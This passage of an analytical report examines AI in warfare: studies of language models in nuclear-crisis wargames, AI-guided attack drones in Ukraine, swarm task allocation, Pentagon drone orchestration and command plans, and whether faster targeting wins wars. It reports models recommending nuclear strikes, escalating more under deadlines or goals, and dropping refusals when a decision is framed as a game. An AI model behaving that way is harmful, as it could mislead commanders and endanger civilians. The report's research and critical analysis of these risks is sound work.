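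*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and it did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

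The players in the simulated discussions hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results.

### From a game to real advice

GPT-5.2's results varied so widely across three of the 2026 studies that any claim about how warlike a model is has to specify the test. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers in the benchmark but reached nuclear use in 64 percent of Payne's games. The third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), asked nine models to advise a state whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win.

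One explanation is that the models are playing a role. Touchent found that several of them, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game. They may be writing what a ruthless player would do, which may differ from what they would tell a government. However, Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but the models still escalated. Military staffs also assign roles and run exercises, so if a model drops its restraint whenever a problem looks like a game, it could do so in a real planning session.

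A war game's rules and the options it offers also affect how models behave. The models in Payne's games could make concessions, but none did. However, his rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and his scenarios warned that backing down would lead to disaster. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

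League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind, and they do not know whether the set goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the two. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of the benchmark with "None of the above" added as an option, and the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models gave were close to an option already on the list.

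If goals do cause the escalation, this is only partly reassuring, because a real commander would also give the model a goal. A model that became less cautious when asked to win would be a dangerous adviser in a war.

Human players escalate too. In Lamparth and colleagues' game, 65 percent of the expert teams that began with de-escalation still took aggressive action in the second move, compared with 73 to 86 percent for the models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they first wrote out a team discussion, which brought them closer to the humans. Rivera and colleagues, however, say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same decisions, so it is unclear whether current models are more reckless than human leaders.

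The models in Payne's games all have successors, which may behave differently, but there is no steady trend towards restraint. In Touchent's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when it was run in English and its side was level or ahead, but it launched in 90 percent of runs when it was losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation, launched in 93 percent of runs when the sides were level. An armed force would therefore have to test the exact version it uses.

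These objections weaken the claim that language models are inherently warlike, but they also make the models' advice harder to trust, since instructions unrelated to the military situation can change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English, which it was already doing, raised that to 93 percent. The same instruction with Japanese in place of English gave 37 percent.

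Asking the question in different forms, as with a ranked list of targets, would expose some of this. Agreement between the answers would be weaker evidence, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### What wargame designers gain

Designers of wargames for training or research can use models whose advice would be unsafe in a real crisis. A reckless move in a game does no harm, and it may show the players a danger they had overlooked.

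Language models can help with a war game without having to judge when to go to war, and much of the benefit comes before and after play. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest having models write scenarios and news updates, prepare answers to questions that players might ask, and look for contradictions in the plot. During a game, a model can help the organisers judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for places where players' actions did not match their stated reasons.

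Models can also play the enemy in wargames. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which people from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian team that had to weigh national priorities and limits on escalation each turn. NSI concluded that AI can sustain effective adversary behaviour and put real pressure on human players. In *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026), Delaporte quotes an account of a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college, according to which AI helped participants get through more work and helped novice planners apply doctrine. Delaporte warns that inexperienced users may come to depend on the software.

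When AI plays every side, designers can run hundreds of wargames in hours, but repetition does not remove a model's bias. If 300 of 1,000 games end in war, that shows how one model plays under one set of rules, not that a real crisis has a 30 percent chance of war. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of earlier events in the game.

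Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are not really wargaming, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They also expect models to lean towards escalation, since the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat. League and Dawson reply that future decisions will probably come from people and AI working together, so wargames should include both. A headquarters could then find out in an exercise whether its officers would overrule a model that recommended a nuclear threat.

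## Autonomous weapons used in large numbers

Planning algorithms and language models give advice that an officer can reject, whereas the software on an attack drone steers the weapon itself, often when nobody can reach it by radio. Autonomous mass is the use of many cheap uncrewed systems, some of which finish an attack or coordinate with one another without a pilot. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributes 95 percent of battlefield strikes to drones. That figure covers every kind of drone, including those a pilot steers all the way to the target.

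### From remote control to swarms

The typical cheap attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone steers it until it hits. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. With autonomous target selection, the software also finds the target and attacks it, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Drones that take off together are a swarm only if they exchange data and divide tasks among themselves.

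| | Who or what picks the target | Who or what steers at the end | Radio link needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Pilot | Pilot | To the pilot |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | None |
| Autonomous target selection | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | None |
| Swarm | A person or software | Usually software | Between drones, while they divide tasks |

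A swarm can be less autonomous than a single drone, because its members may divide up a search and then wait for a person to approve each attack. Terminal guidance can also be hard to classify, because if the software loses a van behind some trees and locks on to a different one, the drone attacks something that nobody chose.

### Why jamming pushes control on board

Radio signals weaken with distance, and hills and trees block them. A drone diving at a truck is far from its pilot, close to the ground and perhaps next to a jammer, so its radio link is most likely to fail just before impact. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025, came home disillusioned partly for this reason. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem.

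Some FPV drones trail an optical fibre instead of using a radio link. No jammer can block the fibre, but its spool adds weight and it can snag. Longer-range drones also have to cope with jamming of satellite navigation. One remedy, which Ukraine's defence ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), is software that works out the drone's position by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images.

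NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of terminal guidance by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew the drone towards an old car, selected it on the screen and let go of the control stick once a red flash confirmed the lock. The drone then flew itself to the moving car. Many times a second, such software finds the target in a new video frame, measures how far it has drifted in the picture and corrects the flight path. The company's system controls the last 500 metres of the flight, which take about 17 seconds at 30 metres per second.

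### Small models on cheap hardware

Language models are much too slow to steer a drone into a moving car. A car travelling at 80 km/h moves 11 metres in half a second, so the drone can miss if a steering correction arrives half a second late. In the WARBENCH tests, even a small, compressed language model took 17 seconds per decision, by which time the drone would already have reached the car. That model has about 3 billion parameters, whereas a small detector can work with about 3 million.

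More computing power also adds weight and drains the battery faster, which reduces the drone's range and the explosives it can carry. Since the drone destroys itself, every component has to be cheap. Most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Russian drones use similar hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* covers 705 AI-related components, mostly commercial-grade electronics, and traces 57 percent of the processors to US-based companies.

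The camera sets another limit, because a detector becomes unreliable when the target covers only a few pixels. At 500 metres, a thermal camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view captures a scene about 577 metres across, so a seven-metre tank covers only 8 pixels. At 100 metres, the tank covers 39. A pilot who has followed a road to the tank has other clues about what those 8 pixels are. This partly explains why automating the last stretch of the flight is easier than automating the search.

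### Hit rates with and without guidance

The best-known hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, automatic guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones are often enough for a target that used to take eight or nine. Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate by CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit. The Fourth Law says its module makes missions two to four times as successful, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law*.

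A rise from 20 to 70 percent is a factor of 3.5, and a rise from 10 to 80 percent is a factor of 8, so the manufacturer's claim is the smallest of the three. The factor depends heavily on the starting hit rate. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rates of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 40 to 75 percent would be a factor of less than 2. Both the lower and higher starting rates may be right for different places, since heavy jamming and inexperienced pilots affect manual drones far more than guided ones.

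None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison of both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming. Crews may save guided drones for vehicles in the open, where recognition works best, and the manufacturers CSIS interviewed benefit from reporting high numbers. An improvement of around two times or more is still plausible, because jamming would explain it. But a hit means only that the drone struck the object it was locked on to, whether or not that was a lawful target.

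The Fourth Law's module sells for $50 to $100, and it would justify that price even if it only doubled a drone's hit rate. A $1,000 drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $6,700 per hit. Adding a $100 module would lower that to about $3,700 if the hit rate doubled, and to about $1,500 if it rose to 75 percent.

### How often crews use it

In early 2025, by Bondar's count, about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or about 0.5 percent, were AI-guided, though she warned that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million. Later evidence covers particular products, such as The Fourth Law's module. RBC-Ukraine reports that around 20 brigades use the module and that operators can choose between manual tracking, AI targeting and a neural-network mode for armoured vehicles.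 A count of equipped drones therefore overstates the number of guided attacks.

The most useful figure on actual use is for the Hornet, a US-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who told the publisher Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months. The source said most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. This fits Axe's account, which dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. But the Hornet figures come from one anonymous person, who did not say how often an operator confirmed the target.

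On the same day, the Russian state agency Tass quoted a Russian security source as saying that most of the Ukrainian drones flew pre-programmed routes, while some sent against high-value targets remained under active control. This does not settle the question either, because a drone can follow a stored route to a fixed address without recognising anything.

Russia also uses terminal guidance. In 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator picks it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukrainian experts told RBC-Ukraine that another Russian model, the V2U, navigates partly by itself and has a range of about 100 km. All the published hit rates come from the Ukrainian side.

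### Drones that choose their own targets

Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon can yet navigate, search, select a target and strike it without a pilot, although each of these abilities exists separately. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see, even though the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. After Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews put tyres and fresh paint on their aircraft, perhaps to confuse image recognition.

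Manufacturers are more optimistic. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In a demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle. Those percentages are confidence scores, which can be high even when the identification is wrong, so they do not contradict the officer's account.

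There is one public claim that drones have killed people whom no operator selected. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a report that, around mid-2024, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. The report calls the drones a swarm, but without evidence that they shared data, they may have been ten separate weapons.

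Such a test is technically plausible, since a detector that can recognise a person can also trigger an attack. It is uncertain whether the test happened, because a developer has commercial reasons to claim to be first. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. But the defence ministry approved The Fourth Law's module, which is designed to steer the final stage, so any such rule is probably narrower.

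### Dividing tasks by auction

Drones that choose targets separately may all attack the same truck. Swarm software can prevent this by holding an auction. Each drone's program scores how useful that drone would be for each task, based on factors such as distance, battery and warhead, and sends the scores to the other drones as bids.

Suppose a swarm has to attack a radar and follow a truck. Drone A scores 10 for the radar and 9 for the truck, and drone B scores 8 and 3. If the highest bid wins, A gets the radar and B gets the truck, for a total of 13, but swapping them would give 17. In a better auction, each task has a price that rises as the drones bid. A scores only 1 point more on the radar than on the truck, so it stops bidding for the radar when the price reaches 1. B scores 5 points more on the radar and can bid up to 5, so it wins the radar and A takes the truck.

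The bids that drones exchange to divide tasks are only a few numbers, so they need much less radio capacity than live video. Drones that fly close together also receive each other's signals more strongly than a distant pilot's, which makes their links harder to jam. If jamming splits the swarm, the two groups may run separate auctions and each send a drone to the same target. As with any optimiser, how well the auction divides tasks depends on the quality of the scores it uses.

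### Spoken orders for many drones

One person cannot steer 50 drones by hand. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator", software that lets one operator direct drones from different makers by voice or text. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for plain-language orders that state effects, limits, timing and priorities, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). One sample order quoted by Breaking Defense tells the drones to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

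Language models are well suited to turning an operator's spoken order into tasks for drones. Speech recognition turns the order into text, and the model converts the text into structured tasks, much as it writes a tool call in Maven. Ordinary software can then check that the named drones exist and have enough battery, and show the result to the operator. A planner or an auction assigns the tasks, and small models on board fly the drones. A delay of two seconds matters little at the start of a mission, and the language model can run on a larger computer at a command post.

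OpenAI's technology in the contest would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no role in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting authority, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Translation can still affect what gets hit. If an officer orders an attack on vehicles north of a canal and the model writes "south", the drones will search the wrong area.

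The risk of error also grows with the number of orders. If a model translates 98 percent of orders correctly and an operator gives 50 orders, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one mistake, and each mistake can misdirect a whole group of drones. If the tasks were shown on a map before the drones acted, an operator with time to look would catch many of these errors.

Elon Musk's companies entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon about limits on military use, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February, after an internal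 ethics review.

On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official who expects the software to reduce operators' workload. No public figures yet show how often the software misinterpreted an order or how many drones one person could manage, so it is too early to call the trials a success.

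### Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" so that it can both buy drones and use them. He said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system built to adapt, more than for any one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

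A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the schedule they issued on 30 November:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services to create career fields for robotics |
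| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command with these powers needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass it in time. That would probably produce a weaker organisation, since the secretary cannot delegate powers that only Congress can grant.

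The new command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, though the one-page memo, as Vincent describes it, does not list the programmes. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that some consolidation had already begun in July, when Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. The orchestrator is a likely candidate for the new command, because Strasiser works for both Project Agincourt and that portfolio manager. Other likely candidates are the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which partly continues the earlier Replicator initiative for thousands of autonomous single-use drones, and Drone Dominance, which buys cheap attack drones through competitions.

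The United States is far from matching Ukraine's drone numbers, even with its Drone Dominance program. The first round offered up to $150 million in contracts at no more than $5,000 per drone (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*). Component shortages then slowed deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). After the second round, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Axe puts Ukraine's annual FPV production in the millions, and at two million a year, Ukrainian factories would make 60,000 in about 11 days.

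### Limits in place of individual approval

Supporters of more autonomy argue that people cannot approve every attack once drones operate in large numbers. If 100 drones were searching at once and each reported a possible target every ten minutes, one operator would get ten requests a minute and have six seconds for each, compared with the 20 seconds that Lavender's reviewers reportedly took. If jamming cut the link, the operator would receive no requests.

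Having a person approve each target becomes impractical when many drones find targets at the same moment, when the link fails, or when an army has too few operators. Large numbers alone do not make it impractical. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, and a modest staff could examine that many targets quite carefully. Terminal guidance already solves part of the problem of failed links, because a person can choose the target before the link fails, but it does not help against a target that appears only after the drone has lost contact.

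Supporters argue that the limits a commander sets before launch, on target type, area and time, can replace approval of each attack. In a hypothetical area of 100 square kilometres containing 200 civilian vehicles, a drone that examined every vehicle and wrongly flagged 2 percent would flag 4. If ten drones each examined them all and made independent errors, each vehicle would have an 18 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, so about 37 vehicles would be flagged. Cutting the area to a tenth, with 20 vehicles in it, would reduce that to about 4. Also allowing only a distinctive target, such as a large missile launcher, might lower the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent and the expected number of vehicles flagged in the smaller area to 0.2.

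Drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Together they would wrongly flag fewer civilian vehicles than drones that made mistakes independently, but several drones might attack each one.

The three limits also differ in how reliably a drone can keep to them. A time limit needs only a clock, and it reduces the number of vehicles that drive into the area after the staff has checked it. An area limit depends on navigation, so if the drone's terrain matching is off by 200 metres, the boundary is off by the same distance. A limit on target type depends on the detector, which may fail in snow or against camouflage.

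It can also be difficult to check afterwards whether a drone stayed within its limits. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave investigators no video or operator's log. It calls for the Pentagon to specify when humans may be out of the loop, because the US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgement without fully defining it.

Limits on autonomous weapons work best when the targets are warships at sea or military vehicles in places that civilians have left, such as parts of the front line. They work poorly when the targets are people, because a camera can rarely establish whether someone may lawfully be attacked. Even a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may be surrendering by the time the drone arrives.

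## Does faster decision-making bring an advantage?

Armed forces justify AI in command mainly by its speed. The argument goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts (the OODA loop). The side that gets through the loop faster should have the advantage. In *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, Delaporte (2026) argues that Maven's tools speed up the loop from observing to acting, although a person still decides. She adds that units that can work out their situation quickly can act on a commander's intent with less direction from above.

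The full argument for speed has five premises:

1. AI shortens a step in the cycle.
2. That step was the bottleneck, so the whole cycle becomes shorter.
3. The quality of decisions holds.
4. A shorter cycle brings a military advantage.
5. The advantage outweighs the added risk of error and escalation.

There is good evidence that AI shortens individual steps. In the DASH experiments, for example, software took seconds to write plans that took people minutes. The other premises are harder to establish, partly because the figures officials quote most often are counts of people or targets rather than measurements of time.

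### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practises the whole targeting cycle, from simulations to live fire at practice targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

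This compares an exercise with a war, in which the 2003 cell faced a real enemy who moved and hid. Probasco gives no times, target counts or error rates for either cell. Her evidence comes from interviews with people who built or used the system and from watching one development exercise. But the difference is a hundredfold, so even if the 2003 cell's work was five times as hard, Maven would still have cut the staff needed for the same work by a factor of 20.

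The result shows a saving in labour rather than a gain in speed, since the small team matched the large one but was no faster. Language models also contributed little to it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the result to 2022, two years before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Much of the gain came from giving artillery staff direct access to satellite data and moving requests through one system.

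Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

### Strike counts from the Iran war

The counts from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, are measurements. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure at a briefing on 2 March, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The two-day total comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The later totals come from three US Central Command fact sheets: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), one covering the first 29 days, and one issued on 6 April, the 38th day.

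| Time since the start | Total targets struck | New targets per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | About 250 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| 29 days | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The totals are rounded, so the daily rates are approximate. The rates measure how much US forces struck, but not how much AI contributed. Caine called the opening attack the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. A force with a long target list ready can strike many targets on the first day, whatever software it uses. The rate seems to have fallen by about three quarters on the second day, presumably because of limits on aircraft, crews and missiles rather than because Maven had slowed down.

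Two comparisons with earlier wars are hard to reconcile. CSIS says the first day's total was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If the 2003 rate was a little under half as high, US forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven. The tenfold figure may refer to how many targets a staff could process.

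Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026). These figures are claims about capacity. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 5,000 figure to Project Maven itself. An anonymous official in Manson's book also described a fivefold gain, so these may all be versions of one estimate. It is also unclear what "process" means. The software may have displayed 5,000 possible targets, or analysts may have verified them.

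US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day. If Maven was processing 5,000 a day, either staff rejected more than nine out of ten or something other than processing limited the number of strikes.

### A ten-hour cycle

Suppose a targeting cycle takes 10 hours. Analysis takes 6 of them, and the other 4 go to confirming the identification, estimating the danger to civilians, getting legal advice, making the decision and briefing the crew.

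| | Analysis | Other steps | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Analysis 10 times faster | 0.6 hours | 4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Analysis another 5 times faster | 0.12 hours | 4 hours | 4.1 hours |

The tenfold gain saves 5.4 hours, but the further fivefold gain saves only 29 minutes. Together they make analysis 50 times faster and the whole cycle 2.4 times faster. Even instant analysis would leave a cycle of 4 hours. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

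new total = time for the other steps + (old analysis time / speed-up)

After the tenfold gain, the other steps take 4 hours, or 87 percent of the cycle. A commander who wants to save another hour has to take most of it from those steps, most of which are human checks. Shortening them by 12 percent would save as much time as making the analysis five times faster again. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that leaders who see how fast it handles information may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs.

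More targets also make the checks harder to do well. If analysts used to pass on 10 targets a day and now pass on 100, the same reviewers must either let 90 wait or give each target a tenth of the attention. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.

Software could relieve a bottleneck in the 72-hour cycle for planning air operations. Planners take 12 to 18 hours to match aircraft, crews, weapons and tankers to missions. The target list closes 36 hours before the flights, because a late addition can force changes throughout the plan. Parcel companies routinely solve similar scheduling problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that an optimiser could produce a schedule in minutes, and that with human review the step might take a few hours. Nobody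 has built the system they propose, and their figures for the current process come from a 2005 dissertation, although they checked that the official timeline has hardly changed.

The main obstacle is data. Suppose a target needs a missile that only specially qualified pilots may fire, and a squadron has two aircraft and two pilots free. If the pilots' qualifications are recorded only in the squadron's spreadsheet, someone has to phone and ask, however fast the software runs. Speeding up one step can also create a bottleneck at another. Artillery that fires sooner and more often runs out of ammunition sooner, unless the supply lorries speed up too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that faster processes rarely improve operations much unless the armed forces also change who decides, who checks and how people supervise the system.

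### Does the quality of decisions hold?

The public evidence on quality is still the 2024 test in which Maven did worse than human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

Faster decisions don't have to be worse, because a staff can use the time it saves to make further checks or develop alternative plans. A shared database can also prevent some errors. Air planners have relied on spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters edit separately. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from last week's copy, an aircraft may bomb a protected site. The evidence so far also points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases in the strike on a school in Minab, which killed 156 people on the first day of the war.

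Even if the error rate stays the same, mistakes increase with the number of strikes. If 2 percent of approved targets are wrong, 1,000 strikes hit 20 wrong targets and 5,000 strikes hit 100. A force that strikes five times as often therefore has to cut its error rate to a fifth to keep the number of mistakes constant. It might accept more mistakes if the extra strikes ended the war sooner.

### More targets and the aims of the war

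On 2 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the campaign's aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and to keep it from ever getting nuclear weapons. At the ceasefire in April he claimed a "capital 'V' military victory", as PBS reported, and Caine said the strikes had destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems and attacked 90 percent of its weapons factories. Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command says the campaign met its military objectives in under 40 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

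But the fighting continued. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Pentagon made a similar mistake in Vietnam when it used body counts to measure progress.

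Feldstein's criticism fits the events better than Hegseth's claim of victory. The United States ran short of targets while the war continued, so finding targets faster could not have ended it. Supporters of speed can reply that a slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles and led to more American deaths. Nobody can test that, and the outcome also depended on negotiations that did not involve Maven. The war shows that a very high rate of strikes is not enough to win, but it does not show how much the speed helped.

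Speed probably helped most on the first day, because an enemy that loses radars, headquarters and commanders within hours has little time to hide the rest. But the first day's attack depended mainly on hitting many targets at once. Staff had prepared hundreds of targets in advance, so they could have taken days over each decision and still achieved surprise.

### When both sides are fast

A faster decision cycle is an advantage only over a slower enemy. If both sides cut their cycles from 10 hours to 4, neither gains on the other, and both may have given up checks to do it. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' advice that the US military must work out how to fight fast and reckless enemy AI agents, which may operate with less oversight. A commander who expects to face such agents has a reason to remove safeguards he would otherwise keep.

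When both sides act faster, leaders also have less time to stop a crisis from growing. Suppose two governments need 12 hours to agree on a pause. If each side takes 10 hours to answer an attack, they have time for one reply before the pause. If each takes one hour, they have time for 12, and any of those replies might hit something that makes the pause impossible. Language models may add to the danger. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to escalate to nuclear use in games with a deadline, though the deadline may not be the only reason.

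So far, this argument is based more on reasoning and wargames than on real wars. It also applies to particular decisions, so a government can let its air defences react in seconds and still require hours of discussion before attacking a new kind of target or a new country.

### Where delay costs lives

The case for speed is much stronger when waiting is dangerous. A ballistic missile fired across the Gulf arrives within minutes, and Caine said that US and partner defences had intercepted hundreds in little more than the first two days of the war. A crew that took four hours to check each missile could not intercept it in time. For this reason, the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have been able to fire automatically since the 1980s, if their operators switch that mode on. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants AI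 that can identify threats amid the confusion of missile defence.

Fast defences can also kill the wrong people. In 2003, Patriot batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later inquiry that found operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions no longer held. In the 2026 war, Kuwaiti fire brought down three American F-15Es, whose crews survived. In Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Hegseth confirmed that this was friendly fire but left it unclear whether automation played any part.

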